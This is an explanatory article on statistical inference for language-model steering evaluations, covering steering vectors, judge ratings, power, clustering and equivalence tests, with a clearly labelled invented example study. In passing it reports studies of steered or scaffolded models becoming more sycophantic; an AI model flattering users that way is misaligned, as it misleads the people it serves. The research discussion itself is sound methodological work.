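# Statistical inference and reporting for null and mixed results in language-model steering evaluations

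## What does a steering evaluation measure, and what are a null and a mixed result?

Steering a large language model means changing its behaviour by intervening on it. The intervention can be as simple as a written instruction, but much of the recent work changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes, then check whether its answers show more of the trait they targeted, such as sycophancy or optimism. Some researchers want to make an assistant safer or more honest, while others want to learn how a model represents a trait internally. A vector that changes behaviour when added is decent evidence about that representation.

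A steering evaluation tests whether the intervention worked. Often the trait doesn't change, changes by an amount that could be noise, or changes in one model but not in another. What researchers can conclude then depends on what they measured and on statistical methods that medicine and psychology developed long ago for the same problem.

### How researchers build a steering vector

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried out on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They start from a question with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the trait. (One of their questions tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents.) They make two copies of the question, append the letter of the trait-showing answer to one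 and the letter of the opposite answer to the other, run both through the model, and record the activations at a chosen layer, at the position of the letter. Then they subtract one record from the other and average over hundreds of questions:

v = average of [ activations with the trait-showing answer − activations with the opposite answer ]

The two copies differ by a single letter, so most of what the activations hold about the topic of the question cancels out. What survives the averaging is, with luck, a direction that goes with the trait. To steer, they add this vector back at every position after the user's prompt, multiplied by a coefficient α:

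steered activations = original activations + α × v

A positive α pushes toward the trait and a negative one away from it.

Steering results depend heavily on the layer and the coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and found that layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. Large coefficients made the text worse. Every study must therefore choose an operating point, the layer and coefficient it uses in the final test. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the layer on one set of questions, chose the coefficient under a limit on how much general ability the model could lose, and fixed both before scoring the test questions.

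CAA is one of several ways to steer a model. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation, can ask for the trait in words. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the trait. These methods can be combined. Panickssery and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model for corrigibility, roughly a model's willingness to let people change it. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt, 0.83 with the CAA vector and 0.93 with both. There are also other ways to find a vector.

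### Three kinds of outcome

The most common measure is a trait score from a judge model. The steered model answers open-ended questions, and the judge, a second language model, rates how strongly the answers show the trait. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had GPT-4.1-mini rate them from 0 to 100.

A revealed preference is a choice the model makes, such as which of two tasks it carries out or how much money it hands over in a game. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case so far in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They showed Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, let it complete whichever it picked, and fitted a utility score to each task from thousands of such choices. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the utilities,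 and used its weights as the steering vector instead of a CAA difference. In the steering test, they added this vector to the layer 23 activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from those on the words of the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders because a model may favour whichever task comes first.

In trials where the model made a choice, its chance of picking the steered task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative strength to about 0.99 at the most positive. A random direction of the same size had no effect, which matters because any large enough disturbance might scramble a model's choices. Gilg and colleagues chose the endpoints of the strength range after seeing the results, so they call the range exploratory. Choosing them afterward hardly matters for a swing this large, but it would matter a lot for a swing of five percentage points.

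The A/B questions in the CAA recipe also provide a related measure that is easier to compute, the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the trait. In these questions, however, the model only picks a statement about what it would do.

Steering can change judge scores and a model's choices by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang steered a small Qwen model toward altruism and had it play a game in which it had earlier cost another player $100 and now decided how much to pay back. Between no steering and the strongest setting, the altruism ratings tripled while the payment rose by half. The answers were already losing coherence at that setting, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. When the model was steered toward forgiveness, ratings rose in every game, and a researcher with only the ratings would have reported a success. In several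 of those games, however, the model's choices became less forgiving. In a trust game after a betrayal, the strongly steered model talked warmly about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious $30 or so.

The third kind of measure is a capability score, which is accuracy on a benchmark unrelated to the trait and is used to detect whether steering damages the model in general. Panickssery and colleagues sampled ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The unsteered model put an average probability of 0.63 on the right answer, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. Raj set a stricter rule for MMLU and two other benchmarks, under which the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy had to stay above −1, −3 or −5 percentage points, depending on the limit. When Raj retested the frozen operating points on fresh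 questions, 37.5% of them kept their behavioural gain and stayed within the 1-point limit, and 72.7% did so with the 3-point limit.

Researchers hope that steering will change the trait and leave the benchmark score unchanged, so they may see a null result as a disappointment on the trait and good news on the benchmark. They should apply the same standard of proof to both.

### The vocabulary, on an invented study

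The following example is a hypothetical study, with made-up numbers throughout. A team steers four models (A, B, C and D) toward five traits: sycophancy, optimism, altruism, caution and forgiveness. It uses two mechanisms, activation addition and a system prompt. It records three outcomes: a judge's rating from 0 to 100, the share of task choices that fit the trait, and accuracy on a capability benchmark. That makes 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 120 tests, including 40 capability tests in which the team hopes to find no change.

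One of the 120 combinations is model A, optimism, activation addition and the judge's rating. The team runs the same 400 prompts through the model with and without the vector. On one prompt, the judge gives 41 to the unsteered answer and 55 to the steered one, so the paired difference is +14. The estimated effect is the average of all 400 paired differences, which in this example is +0.5 points.

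Pairing helps because prompts differ. Some draw a cheerful answer from any model, and subtracting the two scores on each prompt removes that shared effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) quantifies the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual threshold of significance without pairing, and by about 8 with it. Also averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

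The standard error is the typical amount by which an average like +0.5 differs from the true effect by chance. For paired data, it is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of differences (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, 2025). If 400 differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 / √400 = 1 point.

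A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about −1.5 to +2.5. The 95% is the share of intervals computed this way, over many studies, that would contain the true effect if the assumptions behind them hold.

The p-value is the probability of an average at least as far from zero as the one observed if steering had no effect and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. For an average of +0.5 with a standard error of 1, it is 0.62. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the other assumptions because one of them is that nobody chose the analysis for its result. By convention, a result is significant when p is at or below 0.05.

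A false positive occurs when a test finds an effect that doesn't exist. With a 0.05 threshold, this happens in about one in twenty tests of an intervention that does nothing. A false negative occurs when a test misses a real effect. Power, calculated before data collection, is the chance that a test will detect a true effect of a given size. With 400 prompts and a standard error of 1, the power to detect a true shift of 5 points is above 99%. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 4 and the power drops to about 24%, so the test would miss the same shift about three times out of four.

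### Four verdicts

To say that steering had no effect, a team also needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect it would still consider too small to matter. The team declares this margin before seeing the data. Suppose the invented team sets it at 5 rating points in either direction. Each interval then gets one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Where the interval lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
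| Effect in the intended direction | Wholly above zero and reaching past +5 | +4 to +12 |
| Effect in the opposite direction | Wholly below zero and reaching past −5 | −11 to −3 |
| Equivalent to no effect | Wholly between −5 and +5 | −1.5 to +2.5 |
| Inconclusive | Includes zero and reaches past −5, +5 or both | −5.8 to +9.8 |

For a capability score, where there is no trait to push toward, a loss of accuracy counts as the opposite direction.

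The scheme adapts older ones. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) keeps three outcomes, namely positive, negative and inconclusive. Steering needs one more because a steering vector has a way it ought to push, and pushing the wrong way is a finding. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, combines a test against zero with a test against the margin, and allows for a result that passes both, such as an interval from +0.4 to +2.4. That effect is probably real and also too small to care about. The table files it under equivalence, though a careful author would still print the sign. (Lakens reads equivalence off a slightly narrower 90% interval. None of the examples here turns on the difference.)

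Most mistakes come from confusing the last two rows of the table. Model A's interval, from −1.5 to +2.5, came from 400 prompts. Suppose the team had instead run only 25 prompts and found an average shift of +2, with a standard error of 4. The interval would run from −5.8 to +9.8. Neither result is significant, and the p-value is 0.62 for both. But with 400 prompts the team can rule out any shift as large as 5 points, while with 25 it can rule out neither a useful gain of 9 points nor a loss of 5. People who have only the p-value can't see this difference, and they tend to read both results as "it doesn't work". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of Australian students in which 39% took nonsignificant results to mean "no effect", compared with 13% of those who saw confidence intervals.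 Lakens found the same mistake in published work. In one psychology journal, 108 articles contained the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the claim rested on nonsignificance.

In ordinary use, "null result" covers both rows, but some authors now distinguish them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as judges, includes a replication on a Mistral model with an estimate of −0.08 standard deviations and an interval from −0.49 to +0.33, and labels it inconclusive rather than null. That label is right because the interval includes effects worth knowing about, up to a third of a standard deviation in one direction and half of one in the other.

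Results in the wrong direction are just as easy to overlook. In the 13-billion-parameter model of Panickssery and colleagues, adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. It also lowered the average under a system prompt that asked for sycophancy (0.67 to 0.63) and under one that discouraged it (0.60 to 0.57). All three drops come from the same 50 questions, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The table reports no intervals, and the interpretation depends on them. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval for the first drop would run from about −0.06 to just below zero, a small effect in the opposite direction. If the standard deviation were 0.2, it would run from −0.09 to +0.03 and include zero. In either case, a sizeable gain in sycophancy on these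 questions looks unlikely, at least at that layer.

### Mixed results

A result is mixed when the verdict differs across models, traits or tasks. Gilg and colleagues report one. After steering gave them near-total control over Gemma's choices, they ran a pilot on a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, with ten pairs of tasks at each of six layers. The probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than it had predicted Gemma's. But steering along it produced a swing in Qwen's choices of at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and the swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 at strengths up to forty times greater.

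The paper reports this as a negative result, and it is convincing evidence that Qwen does not respond the way Gemma does under the methods tried. It does not settle whether Qwen responds at all. If the swing varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a guess, for illustration), ten pairs would give a 95% interval from about −0.15 to +0.27, using the t multiplier of 2.26 for a sample of that size. The evidence therefore supports an effect in the intended direction for Gemma and is inconclusive about a modest effect for Qwen.

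Two models can also get different verdicts when steering affects them equally. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of the same true effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that one result is significant and the other is not. If the optimism vector had the same effect on models A and B in the invented study, and each test had 80% power, one model would be labeled "responding" and the other "resisting" about a third of the time.

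## How many prompts, samples and steering vectors does a study need?

The verdict on a steering effect depends on the width of its confidence interval, and a team that computes this width only from the spread across prompts will often get it wrong. Suppose the team in the invented study repeated its test of optimism in model A from scratch. It would write different prompts. Even the old prompts would get different answers if the sampling temperature were above zero, because the model then picks each word partly at random. The team would also collect different contrastive examples, which would produce a slightly different vector. It might reword the prompt template (the fixed text around each question) or use another judge model. Any of these changes would move the estimate, and adding prompts compensates for only some of them.

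### A variance formula

When the sources of noise are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

SE² = σ²_vector / V + σ²_template / T + σ²_judge / J + σ²_prompt / n + σ²_answer / (n × K)

V, T, J and n are the numbers of vectors, templates, judges and prompts, and K is the number of answers to each prompt in each condition. Each σ is the standard deviation in the steering effect due to one source of variation. For example, σ_vector is how much the effect varies between vectors from different sets of examples, after averaging over everything else.

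Each term shrinks only when the count it is divided by grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a ten-term version that includes interactions, such as judges disagreeing about particular items. The formula is for language-model evaluations in general and has no term for steering vectors, so steering researchers have to add one.

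Suppose a study measures a yes/no outcome, such as whether the model picks the task the team wants it to pick. The effect has a standard deviation of 0.03 (3 percentage points) between vectors and 0.45 between prompts, and every vector runs on the same 600 prompts. With one vector, the standard error is √(0.03² + 0.45²/600), or about 0.035. With five vectors, it falls to about 0.023. Keeping one vector and using 6,000 prompts would only reduce the standard error to about 0.031, and no number of prompts would take it below 0.03.

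Wang points out that using many questions averages out the effects of a sampling seed, which acts separately on each question, but not those of a training seed, which changes the whole model at once. A steering vector behaves like a training seed, so its effects don't average out over more questions either.

### One vector, or the recipe that makes vectors

The calculation needs the vector term only if the claim goes beyond the vector that the team tested. For the claim that this particular vector makes model A more optimistic, the standard error is 0.45/√600, or 0.018. A claim that contrastive activation addition has this effect is broader, because another team using the same method will get a different vector. For that claim, a study of one vector has a sample size of one, regardless of how many prompts it uses.

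Positive results often need only the narrow claim, since a vector that works is useful even if others don't. But the failure of one particular vector is of little interest, so null results nearly always come with the broad claim, and the missing term matters most for them.

Published figures for the spread between vectors vary widely. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines on two Gemma 2 models. They rebuilt each intervention five times from different subsets of 24 examples per concept, and scored the results from 0 to 2 on a combined measure of concept expression, relevance and fluency. In the 2-billion-parameter model, DiffMean, a close relative of CAA, had an average gain of 0.027, and the standard deviation between subsets, averaged over concepts, was 0.039. Because the spread was larger than the gain, a team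 that built one vector for one concept could easily have found an improvement, no change or a loss.

Some of that spread may not reflect differences in vector quality. Yang and colleagues also ran a control with shuffled example labels, so that the vectors carried no information about the concept, and the standard deviation was 0.034. Much of the variation may therefore come from the model's responses to individual prompts shifting with any change of vector. Using more prompts would average that out. Yang and colleagues note that their main confidence intervals leave out variation between training subsets, generation noise and judging noise.

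At the other extreme, the results in *CircuitSteer* (2026) look very stable. Its method builds vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Its developers rebuilt the vectors from two random draws of contrastive examples. The rebuilt vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 in two tests), and sycophancy fell by 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.003. But two draws are very weak evidence about a standard deviation. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from a bit under half the observed value to about 32 times that value, or almost 0.1. With five vectors, the upper limit would be about 2.9 times the observed value.

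Ten draws are better still, and *Genesis Steering* (2026), a study of how to select training examples, uses ten random subsets as a baseline. In one comparison, vectors from random subsets (128 examples for each side of the contrast) had an average steerability score of 0.966, with scores ranging from 0.949 to 0.981. A vector from carefully selected examples has to score above that range before the improvement can be attributed to the selection.

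### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Sampling more answers usually takes less work than writing more prompts, but it reduces only part of the noise. Wang splits the total into data noise, which comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Rerunning a test on the same questions reveals only the prediction noise. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52, and each model always answers a given question the same way. A rerun would reproduce the gap exactly, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

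Wang measured noise on many benchmarks and more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, and found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons. The gap was widest between closely related models. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software problems, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. A steered and an unsteered model share all their weights, so sampling repeated answers may help just as much in steering studies. This is a guess, because all of Wang's data are scores for correct answers rather than ratings of a trait.

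In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. When the answer is a single letter, as in the A/B questions from the CAA recipe, researchers can reach that limit without sampling by reading the probability of each letter.

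Miller advises against turning the temperature down to zero as a shortcut. In a true/false example, doing so rounds every probability to 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang saw something similar on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, but the total noise barely changed.

### Clustering and the design effect

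A serious mistake is to count repeated answers as if they were separate prompts. Answers to one prompt resemble each other, so each additional one carries less new information. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of samples per prompt, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in the paired differences that comes from the prompt. With 100 prompts, 10 samples each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,000 samples carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. A standard error that treats them all as independent would be too small by a factor of 1.9. Drawing more samples from the same 100 prompts could not raise the equivalent number of independent samples above 100/0.3, or about 333.

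When every prompt has the same number of answers, the team can simply average the ten paired differences for each prompt and compute the standard error from the 100 averages. If the number of answers varies by prompt, the team can use clustered standard errors instead.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, shows how much ρ can vary. The experiment ran each of 36 tasks 13 times, giving 468 pairs per model. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so the effective sample size ranged from about 195 independent pairs down to 38, barely more than the number of tasks.

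The same problem arises whenever items come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Paraphrases of a question also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning changes traits such as self-interest, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Kaplan treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent units. The same rule should apply to the many trait evaluations that consist of a few scenarios with small variations.

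For capability scores, even a tiny correlation can matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two of the models were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and although the correlation within subjects (ρ) was only 0.036, the design effect was 31.5. This raised the required number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. A steering vector that damaged only arithmetic would produce the same pattern. The correction is appropriate only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects, and 14 groups are few for estimating it, so Kotawala presents it as a sensitivity analysis.

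### Judges and templates

Messing's study is the main evidence that ordinary standard errors understate uncertainty. In its safety test, three judge models rated 141 responses from four AI systems, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Their disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to particular wordings added 12.4%. In this test and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide.

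Confidence intervals based on a single judge and wording can become less reliable with more data. Messing ran a simulation on 4,676 head-to-head comparisons of chatbot answers, taking the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. The single-judge intervals were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time instead of 95%, because they had narrowed around one judge's result for one wording.

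These percentages don't carry over directly to steering, because they describe the level of a score and a steering study measures a difference. If a judge scores every answer five points too high, the error cancels when the unsteered score is subtracted from the steered one. Kaplan relies on this argument when comparing models before and after fine-tuning, and found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. Errors that steering itself causes in the judge's scores don't cancel. The judge might mistake a stilted style for caution, or miss optimism in a reply that has started to ramble. In a steering study, σ_judge refers only to this kind of error.

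It is still worth having a second and third judge rate the outputs to see whether the steering effect changes. This takes little extra work because the outputs already exist. Messing projected that using three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single rating. The full set of ratings, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%.

Template noise can look negligible until one template disrupts the answer format. In Messing's test on MMLU, four wordings of the question gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to run too long and get cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Steering can also disrupt the answer format, and a team with a single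 template could mistake this for a change in the trait or a loss of ability.

### The sample size for a yes/no outcome

The required number of prompts can be derived for a single vector, template and judge. Each prompt gets one steered and one unsteered answer, and each answer either shows the trait or doesn't. The paired difference is +1 if only the steered answer shows the trait, −1 if only the unsteered answer does, and 0 if the two agree. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of prompts with differences of +1 and −1. The true effect is δ = p₊ − p₋, and the discordance, the share of prompts whose two answers differ on the trait, is p_d = p₊ + p₋.

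The square of the paired difference is 1 on discordant prompts and 0 on the others, so its average is p_d. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives p_d − δ², and the standard error is √((p_d − δ²)/n). To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

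n = (z₀.₉₇₅ + z₀.₈)² (p_d − δ²) / δ²

where z₀.₉₇₅ = 1.96 and z₀.₈ = 0.84. With a discordance of 0.20 and an effect of 5 percentage points, n is about 620. If the team gave different prompts to the steered and unsteered models, and about half the answers showed the trait, it would need about 1,570 prompts for each. Kotawala found a similar advantage in 40 real comparisons between models, where the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired formula implied.

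| True effect | Discordance 0.10 | Discordance 0.20 | Discordance 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 310 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,250 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 7,840 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, and doubling the discordance roughly doubles it. These figures are for a single test for an effect. Correcting for multiple tests raises them, and showing that there is no effect requires a separate calculation.

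The team can choose n but not the discordance. *Qistas* (2026), a preregistered protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment of groups, assumes 30% and also tabulates power for other values, which is sensible when the true value is unknown. A pilot at the intended operating point is better than an assumed value, because stronger steering changes more answers. Some discordance would occur even without steering. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, two independent samples from it will differ half the time. Kaplan therefore compares two independent samples from the same unmodified model before testing anything else, and a steering team could do the same to measure how much of its discordance is sampling noise. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise.

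Using a calculator for unpaired data can make the sample size too small here. Kotawala describes a shortcut in which researchers calculate a sample size from the variance of one model's scores and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores. This leaves out half the variance of the difference. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of the required 1,028.

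The same derivation applies to judge ratings, with the variance of the paired differences replacing p_d − δ². If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the invented study, detecting a true shift of 5 points requires 7.85 × 20²/5², or about 126 prompts.

None of these numbers accounts for variation between vectors, so a claim about the recipe needs a larger study. The earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.03 between vectors. To detect a 5-point effect with 80% power, the standard error must be no larger than 0.018. Two vectors can't achieve that with any number of prompts. Three would need about 11,000 prompts, five about 1,460, ten about 890 and twenty about 740. Under these assumptions, five to ten vectors would be reasonable, with somewhat more prompts at the lower end because five vectors give only a rough estimate of the spread between vectors. If the standard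 deviation between vectors were 0.01, a single vector with about 930 prompts would be enough, but a team can't estimate that standard deviation from a single vector.

### The minimum detectable effect

Often the number of prompts is already fixed, because the team is using an existing benchmark or reading someone else's paper. The same equation then gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the study would detect with 80% probability:

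minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SE

For the judge's ratings in the invented study, that is 2.8 points with 400 prompts and 11.2 points with 25. The study could still detect a smaller effect, but it would miss it more than one time in five.

Two comparisons on the same benchmark can have very different minimum detectable effects. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, includes some comparisons where the two versions disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. It treats a gain of 3.0 points in one of these as more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between versions that disagreed more often. A steering paper should therefore report the minimum detectable effect for each comparison, since a strong vector and a weak one will produce different rates of disagreement even on identical prompts.

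Language researchers started to take statistical power seriously after Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, analyzed it for GLUE, then a standard collection of language tasks. They estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.62 percentage points on MRPC, a task with 1,725 test items. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.63 points. They predicted that only 46% of all the claimed improvements they examined had adequate power. They also warned that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true effect.

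Card and colleagues were working with classifiers that give one answer per item. Miller adapted the calculation to models that answer differently each time:

n = (z₀.₉₇₅ + z₀.₈)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the true difference between models A and B, while σ²_A and σ²_B are their prediction noise and K_A and K_B the numbers of answers per question. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. It could never fall below about 6.6. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but ω² includes the covariance between the two models, so this version is paired.)

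Later work measured quantities that Card and Miller had to assume, and added sources of noise that they left out. Wang measured data and prediction noise on real benchmarks, Messing added noise from judges and wordings, and Kotawala tested the paired formula on real data. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library for power calculations, paired tests and clustered intervals. None of these papers accounts for variation between steering vectors.

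### When to simulate instead

The formulas assume that the average paired difference follows a normal distribution and that the team knows its variance. These assumptions work well for ordinary yes/no data. Kotawala took three real pairs of models, drew 1,000 random subsets of the prescribed size for each pair, and ran the test on every subset. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the subsets, against a target of 80%.

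When the assumptions are doubtful, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher writes a short program that generates artificial data with an assumed effect and realistic noise, runs the planned test on the data, and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of runs in which the result is significant and has the right sign. The effect and noise are still guesses, so it makes sense to try a range of values for each.

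One reason to simulate is that there may be few discordant prompts. For a 10-point effect with a discordance of 0.10, the table above gives 70 prompts, of which about seven would be discordant, all in the same direction. An exact test needs at least six such prompts to reach significance, and its power with about 70 prompts is roughly 73%, not 80%.

A study may need more prompts when many judge ratings are at the end of the scale. Suppose 40% of the unsteered answers in the invented study already had the maximum rating for optimism. Steering couldn't raise those, so a 5-point shift in the other answers would average out to a 3-point shift overall, and the team would need about 215 prompts instead of 126. Real ratings can also be lopsided. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked a model for neutral answers, and their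 judge gave these a median sycophancy score of 8 but a mean of 6.04. They also found that the variance of repeated ratings of the same item grew about tenfold across three sampling temperatures for the judge, although the average ratings still ranked the levels of sycophancy equally well. A power calculation could therefore be far off if it uses a variance measured at a different judge temperature.

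Simulation is also useful when data are clustered or vectors are few, and especially when both are true. The program can draw a few vectors, then prompts within scenarios, then answers to each prompt, so that the simulation checks the test against all these sources of variation at once.

### Power computed from the observed effect

Researchers sometimes calculate "observed power" after an experiment by treating the observed effect as the true one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an "achieved power" above 0.99 for a pooled increase of 12.8 percentage points in sycophancy, and between 0.42 and 0.80 for individual models. These figures add no information beyond the p-value. If z is the observed effect divided by its standard error, the observed power is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z − 1.96.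 The p-value also depends only on z, so each can be calculated from the other. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and one of 0.005 to about 80%. Hoenig and Heisey described this problem in *The Abuse of Power* (2001), and Card and colleagues and Kotawala repeat the warning.

Observed power is most misleading for null results. In the invented study, the tests with 400 and with 25 prompts have the same p-value and therefore the same observed power, about 8%, even though their minimum detectable effects are very different. An author also can't cite high observed power to show that a null result is trustworthy, because a nonsignificant result always has an observed power of about 50% or less. Among nonsignificant results, higher observed power goes with a lower p-value, which is stronger evidence against the null.

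The sycophancy paper also reports that 200 answers per group gave the study 80% power to detect a standardized difference of 0.28, which is about 14 percentage points when roughly half the answers are sycophantic. This figure is more useful because it depends only on the design, so it is informative whatever the result.

The minimum detectable effect is informative for the same reason, provided that nobody then compares the observed effect with it. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* notes that such a comparison only restates the p-value. Kotawala acknowledges the same about the ratio of a benchmark's size to the size needed to detect the observed gap. For two models 0.46 points apart on a benchmark of 10,042 questions, the ratio is about one half. This is equivalent to a p-value of 0.049, although it sounds like a serious shortage of data.

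*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how different models use the same stored memories, found a difference of 0.009 in its main measure, with an interval from −0.014 to +0.033. It uses its standard errors to calculate a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033 and correctly concludes that the data can't distinguish a small effect from none. It also estimates that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as much data. This estimate is much less reliable, because the 0.009 could be mostly noise. The interval includes 0.033, which the existing sample is about large enough to detect, as well as zero, for which no sample would be large enough.

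## When can a study say that steering had no effect?

A team with a nonsignificant result can't rule out a 5-point effect just because its study had an 80% chance of detecting one. The estimate can miss significance and still lie close to 5. Suppose the team measures a yes/no choice on 620 prompts with a discordance of 0.20, which gives the required power, and finds a shift of +3.4 points. The standard error is 1.8 points, the p-value is 0.06, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to +6.9. A true effect of 5 points would fit these data better than no effect. To rule out a 5-point effect, the team has to test for it directly.

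### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test assumes that steering has no effect and checks whether the data contradict this. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and researchers can claim equivalence only if their data contradict that. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. A small, noisy study easily gets a nonsignificant result but usually fails an equivalence test.

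The standard procedure, two one-sided tests or TOST, splits the assumption into two parts. One is that the true effect is −m or lower, where m is the margin, and the other is that it is +m or higher. If d is the observed difference, the test statistics are

z against −m = (d + m) / SE

z against +m = (m − d) / SE

Each has to exceed 1.645, which a standard normal variable does 5% of the time. Suppose the margin is 5 points, the discordance is 0.20 and the observed difference is 1 point. The verdict then depends on the number of prompts:

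| | 685 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
| p-value against −5 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| p-value against +5 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 90% interval | −1.8 to +3.8 | −4.2 to +6.2 |
| Verdict | Equivalent | Inconclusive |

Both tests have to succeed, so the TOST p-value is the larger of the two p-values. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports this value for its comparison of two kinds of probe. The team doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the true effect can't be both below −5 and above +5. At most one of the two assumptions is therefore true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

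The 90% interval is a quicker way to do the same check. It extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it lies inside the margin exactly when both tests succeed. The risk of a false claim of equivalence is still 5%, even though the interval is narrower than the usual 95% one.

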